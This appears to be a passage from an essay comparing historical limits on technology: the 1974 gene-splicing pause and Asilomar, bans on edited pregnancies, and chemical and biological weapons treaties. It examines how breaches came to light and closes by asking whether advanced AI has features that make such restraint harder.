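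No other births of edited children are publicly known, but this is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because an edited child looks like any other. Proving the edit would require DNA from the child and usually from the parents. He Jiankui wanted recognition, but a private clinic and its customers might prefer secrecy. If a clinic in one country created an edited child, other countries could still enforce their own bans, although prospective parents could travel to avoid them.

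### The gene-splicing pause

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter also asked for caution about adding other animal DNA, but it did not restrict most biological research. The halt applied to research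 itself because its purpose was to prevent laboratory accidents.

The pause had no inspectors or penalties. Only a few laboratories had the necessary skills, and their leaders mostly knew one another, reviewed each other's papers and relied on the same funders. The laboratories also shared materials, and Stanley Cohen, who signed the letter, asked scientists who requested a widely used piece of carrier DNA from his laboratory to promise not to use it for the risky experiments.

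About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the seven-month-old pause with safety rules. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, while riskier ones would need sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines based on this approach for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as no evidence of harm appeared.

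Nobody is known to have broken the pause, but in 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were working on the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. *Science* made this public several months later. By then several groups were racing to make insulin in bacteria, which promised great scientific prestige and large commercial rewards. Genentech, founded in 1976, made human insulin first. It built its gene from laboratory chemicals, so the guidelines, written mainly for DNA taken from living things, did not require the strict containment that slowed a rival team at Harvard. As a private company, Genentech was also not bound by the rules for NIH grants.

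Part of the field worked in secret. Brezhnev ordered the creation of Biopreparat three months before Berg's letter. One of the programme's aims was to make germs more resistant to antibiotics, which was the kind of experiment the letter asked scientists to defer. It is unclear whether Soviet military laboratories tried any of these experiments during the seven months, and Berg's colleagues would not have known if they had.

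### What the cases suggest

The table compares how the best-known breaches came to light.

| Rule | Breach | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, on use | Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia | Victims and witnesses | Weeks |
| Biological Weapons Convention, on development | Soviet programme | A defector | About 15 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, on both | Syria's sarin attack in 2017 | Victims, then investigators | Hours for the attack, almost seven months for the official finding |
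| Bans on edited pregnancies | He Jiankui's experiment | A journalist, then He Jiankui | Weeks after the twins' birth |
| NIH guidelines, on research | San Francisco insulin experiment | A magazine | Several months |

Breaches of the use bans came to light sooner, mostly because they harmed people who could complain. But the difference between the Soviet and San Francisco cases suggests that secrecy matters as much as the kind of rule. Both breaches happened inside laboratories, but people at the San Francisco university talked and published, while the Soviet state could imprison anyone who did.

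Rivals' restraint also depended on what they expected to gain. Biologists who paused in 1974 gave up a few months of research and could trust most of their competitors to do the same. Complying became harder once someone could win the race for insulin. The Soviet government thought it was still racing the United States even after the United States had dropped out. Most fertility clinics had no comparable reason to follow He Jiankui.

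The success of a use ban does not reliably predict whether a development ban will hold. The Soviet Union seems to have kept the ban on use but certainly broke the ban on development. With embryos, the limit on use held better than the attempted limit on research, although researchers accepted the limit on use partly because it left them free to work. The gene-splicing pause shows that a halt on research can hold for seven months without an earlier use ban.

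### Limits of the comparison

Five rules in two fields are a very small sample, and all five are famous. Technologies that people decided not to build tend to get little attention, so history may make restraint look rarer than it was. Governments abandoned most of the 30 or more nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up plans for radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. But the record may also overstate restraint, because a secret programme that nobody exposed would look like successful restraint.

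Another objection is that armies had little use for the weapons they gave up. In British sea trials, sunlight sometimes cut the survival of airborne germs from minutes to seconds. Germs can take days to disable anyone, and some can spread back to the attacker's own troops. Countries with nuclear weapons also had a quicker way to threaten an enemy's cities. Grunden and Tuovinen therefore think deterrence and technical limits partly explain why there has been so little chemical and biological warfare since 1925. Davis, however, argues that the American programme had succeeded in making usable weapons. The Soviet Union also valued such weapons enough to employ tens of thousands of people, so the treaty may have restrained mainly the governments that wanted them least.

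Commercial stakes were small in most of these cases. Nerve gas had no consumer market, no biotechnology company had a spliced gene ready to sell in 1974, and a few start-ups still only hope for a market in edited children. It was also easier to give up technologies that would have taken many years to develop, had an uncertain reward and offered nothing to sell in the meantime. Advanced AI has few of these features. Each new model can earn money before the next is built, many organisations share the work, and the same system can serve a business, a laboratory or an army.
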